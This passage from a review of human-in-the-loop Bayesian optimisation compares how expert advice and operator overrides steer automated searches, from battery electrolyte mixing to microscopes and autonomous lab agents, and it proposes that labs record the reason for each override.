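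Xu and colleagues tested COBOL with four battery experts on four kinds of electrolyte. Before the search, each expert accepted or rejected 50 random mixtures, and a model fitted to those answers then replaced the expert during the search. On the two more conventional electrolytes, COBOL beat every other method. On the two emerging ones, the experts' own picks were worse than random mixtures, but COBOL did about as well as the standard optimiser. For these two, CoExBO had trouble converging, which fits the worry that its no-harm guarantee takes effect too late to help in a search of 40 tests.

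The failure on new materials is a useful warning, because these were knowledgeable people working in their own field. But the experts never judged a live proposal or read an explanation. Surprisingly, the design also gives the expert no veto over the standard candidate, so the program may test B even if it would scorch the lining.

### Occasional advice and a second model

Waiting for a person in every round would slow an automated lab. *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024) describes an optimiser that runs continuously while an expert compares pairs of settings whenever convenient. The optimiser draws one plausible curve from the surrogate and one from a model of the expert's preferences, adds them, and tests the setting where the sum is highest.

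A simulated expert gave three comparisons at a time, in only a tenth of the rounds on average. This advice improved the search on all four mathematical test functions when the surrogate was a Gaussian process. With a neural network surrogate, the advice made the search worse on one function, even though the expert knew where the best setting was. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to the fixed weight given to the expert's preferences, and suggest reducing that weight as results accumulate. Their method has no other protection against bad advice, and it doesn't let an expert stop a particular test.

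A second model can provide the protection. In *Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties*, A V, Shilton and colleagues (2024) ask experts to compare designs on qualities that nobody measures. For a spacecraft shield, the expert might say which design's front plate would shatter debris better. The program fits one surrogate with these qualities as extra inputs and another without them, and in each round it uses whichever gives the data the higher likelihood.

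The baker could compare bakes by how moist the crumb looks, which is much closer to how bakers think than a pair of oven settings. The safeguard depends on an accurate comparison of the two surrogates, though, and five or six tests provide little data for one. These experiments again used a program as the expert, including the two on battery manufacturing, where its preferences came from published measurements.

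The designs differ most in what they allow a person to stop:

| Design | Can the person stop a particular test? | Protection against bad advice | Who gave the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from alternatives | Yes, by picking another | Every option has a fairly high acquisition score | Six postgraduates, during the search |
| Accept or reject (COBOL) | Only an expert-guided one | Two checks and a proof about long-run regret | Four battery experts, beforehand |
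| Occasional comparisons | No | None | Programs |
| Second model | No | Uses the surrogate that fits the data better | Programs |

None of these experiments compared people with and without explanations. They also combine two kinds of objection that a better design would separate. "I doubt that B will be good" is an opinion, and the optimiser should give it less weight as evidence accumulates. "B will scorch the lining" describes a physical limit, which cake scores from other settings can't overturn. With a separate button for each, the optimiser could learn from opinions and exclude any setting reported as impossible. Someone would still need to check the claimed limits occasionally, since the expert could call any disliked setting impossible.

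### Operators of real instruments

Automated microscopes are a good setting for studying real overrides, because an optimiser can choose thousands of measurement points while an operator watches. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes the usual division of labour, in which the algorithm quickly decides where to measure while the operator monitors it at a human pace and adjusts its behaviour. The operator therefore overrides a policy, such as the weight on exploration, and seldom an individual proposal.

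*Post-Experiment Forensics and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues, 2023) presents displays for supervising an optimiser that runs a scanning probe microscope. One plots the predicted value and the uncertainty at each chosen point, which shows roughly why the optimiser chose it. Another compares the surrogate at each step with the surrogate after all 200 steps, so that an operator can see which early decisions rested on bad predictions. The team replayed the search on thin-film measurements it had already collected, because that was the only way to compare different search paths on the same sample.

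*Building Workflows for Interactive Human in the Loop Automated Experiment* (Pratiush, Roccapriore and colleagues, 2024) describes similar work with an electron microscope, also on existing data. Over two years of real experiments, the researchers had noticed that a search sometimes got stuck in one place or kept measuring one type of structure. Their operator can respond by changing the acquisition function or the signal feature that the optimiser is trying to maximise.

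Whether an operator notices that a search is stuck can depend on which display they see. In *Unraveling the Impact of Initial Choices and In-Loop Interventions on Learning Dynamics* (2024), the surrogate's uncertainty fell smoothly even though the microscope had stopped exploring, as it might in a successful search. An operator who relied on the uncertainty curve would not have intervened, but a map of the measured points showed that the search was stuck, because the points clustered in a few spots.

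No study seems to have counted how often microscope operators overrode an optimiser and compared the results with what would have happened otherwise. Recent reports on autonomous systems do record how often people stepped in, but mostly for reasons other than disagreement with the system's choices. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran an instrument for analysing the composition of thin films. The agent made 35 measurements in 8.1 hours, and the operator attended for 40 minutes. The operator physically intervened once, to realign the instrument's source after the agent requested help rather than to override its choice of test, and the next attempt passed quality control.

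The agent in *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) ran machine-learning experiments for more than 30 days. People gave it instructions about once every three to five days, mostly to change direction, for example by switching to another type of model. In its best project, it tried over 200 configurations and improved the target measure by 52%. Short automatic trial runs found faults such as mismatched data shapes in 18% of planned experiments and stopped them before launch. For such faults, a mechanical check is better than a person reading explanations. It is unknown whether the human instructions helped, because there was no comparison run without them.

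People also help to interpret results. In the automated chemistry lab of *La Agente Óptima* (2026), the first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, and the result passed the automatic analysis. Either the reaction had produced nothing or the analysis had missed the signal. The agent worked through the question with the operator while the search continued in the background. An optimiser that treated a false zero as real would avoid similar experiments, so correcting one reading could matter more than overriding several proposals.

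Labs could collect the missing evidence as they work. Whenever an operator overrides a proposal, the software could record the reason and, in a random fifth of cases, test the rejected setting as well. Twenty overrides would require about four extra tests. Comparing only immediate results would undervalue exploratory proposals, but it would quickly show whether the objections about clogged dispensers and scorched linings were correct.
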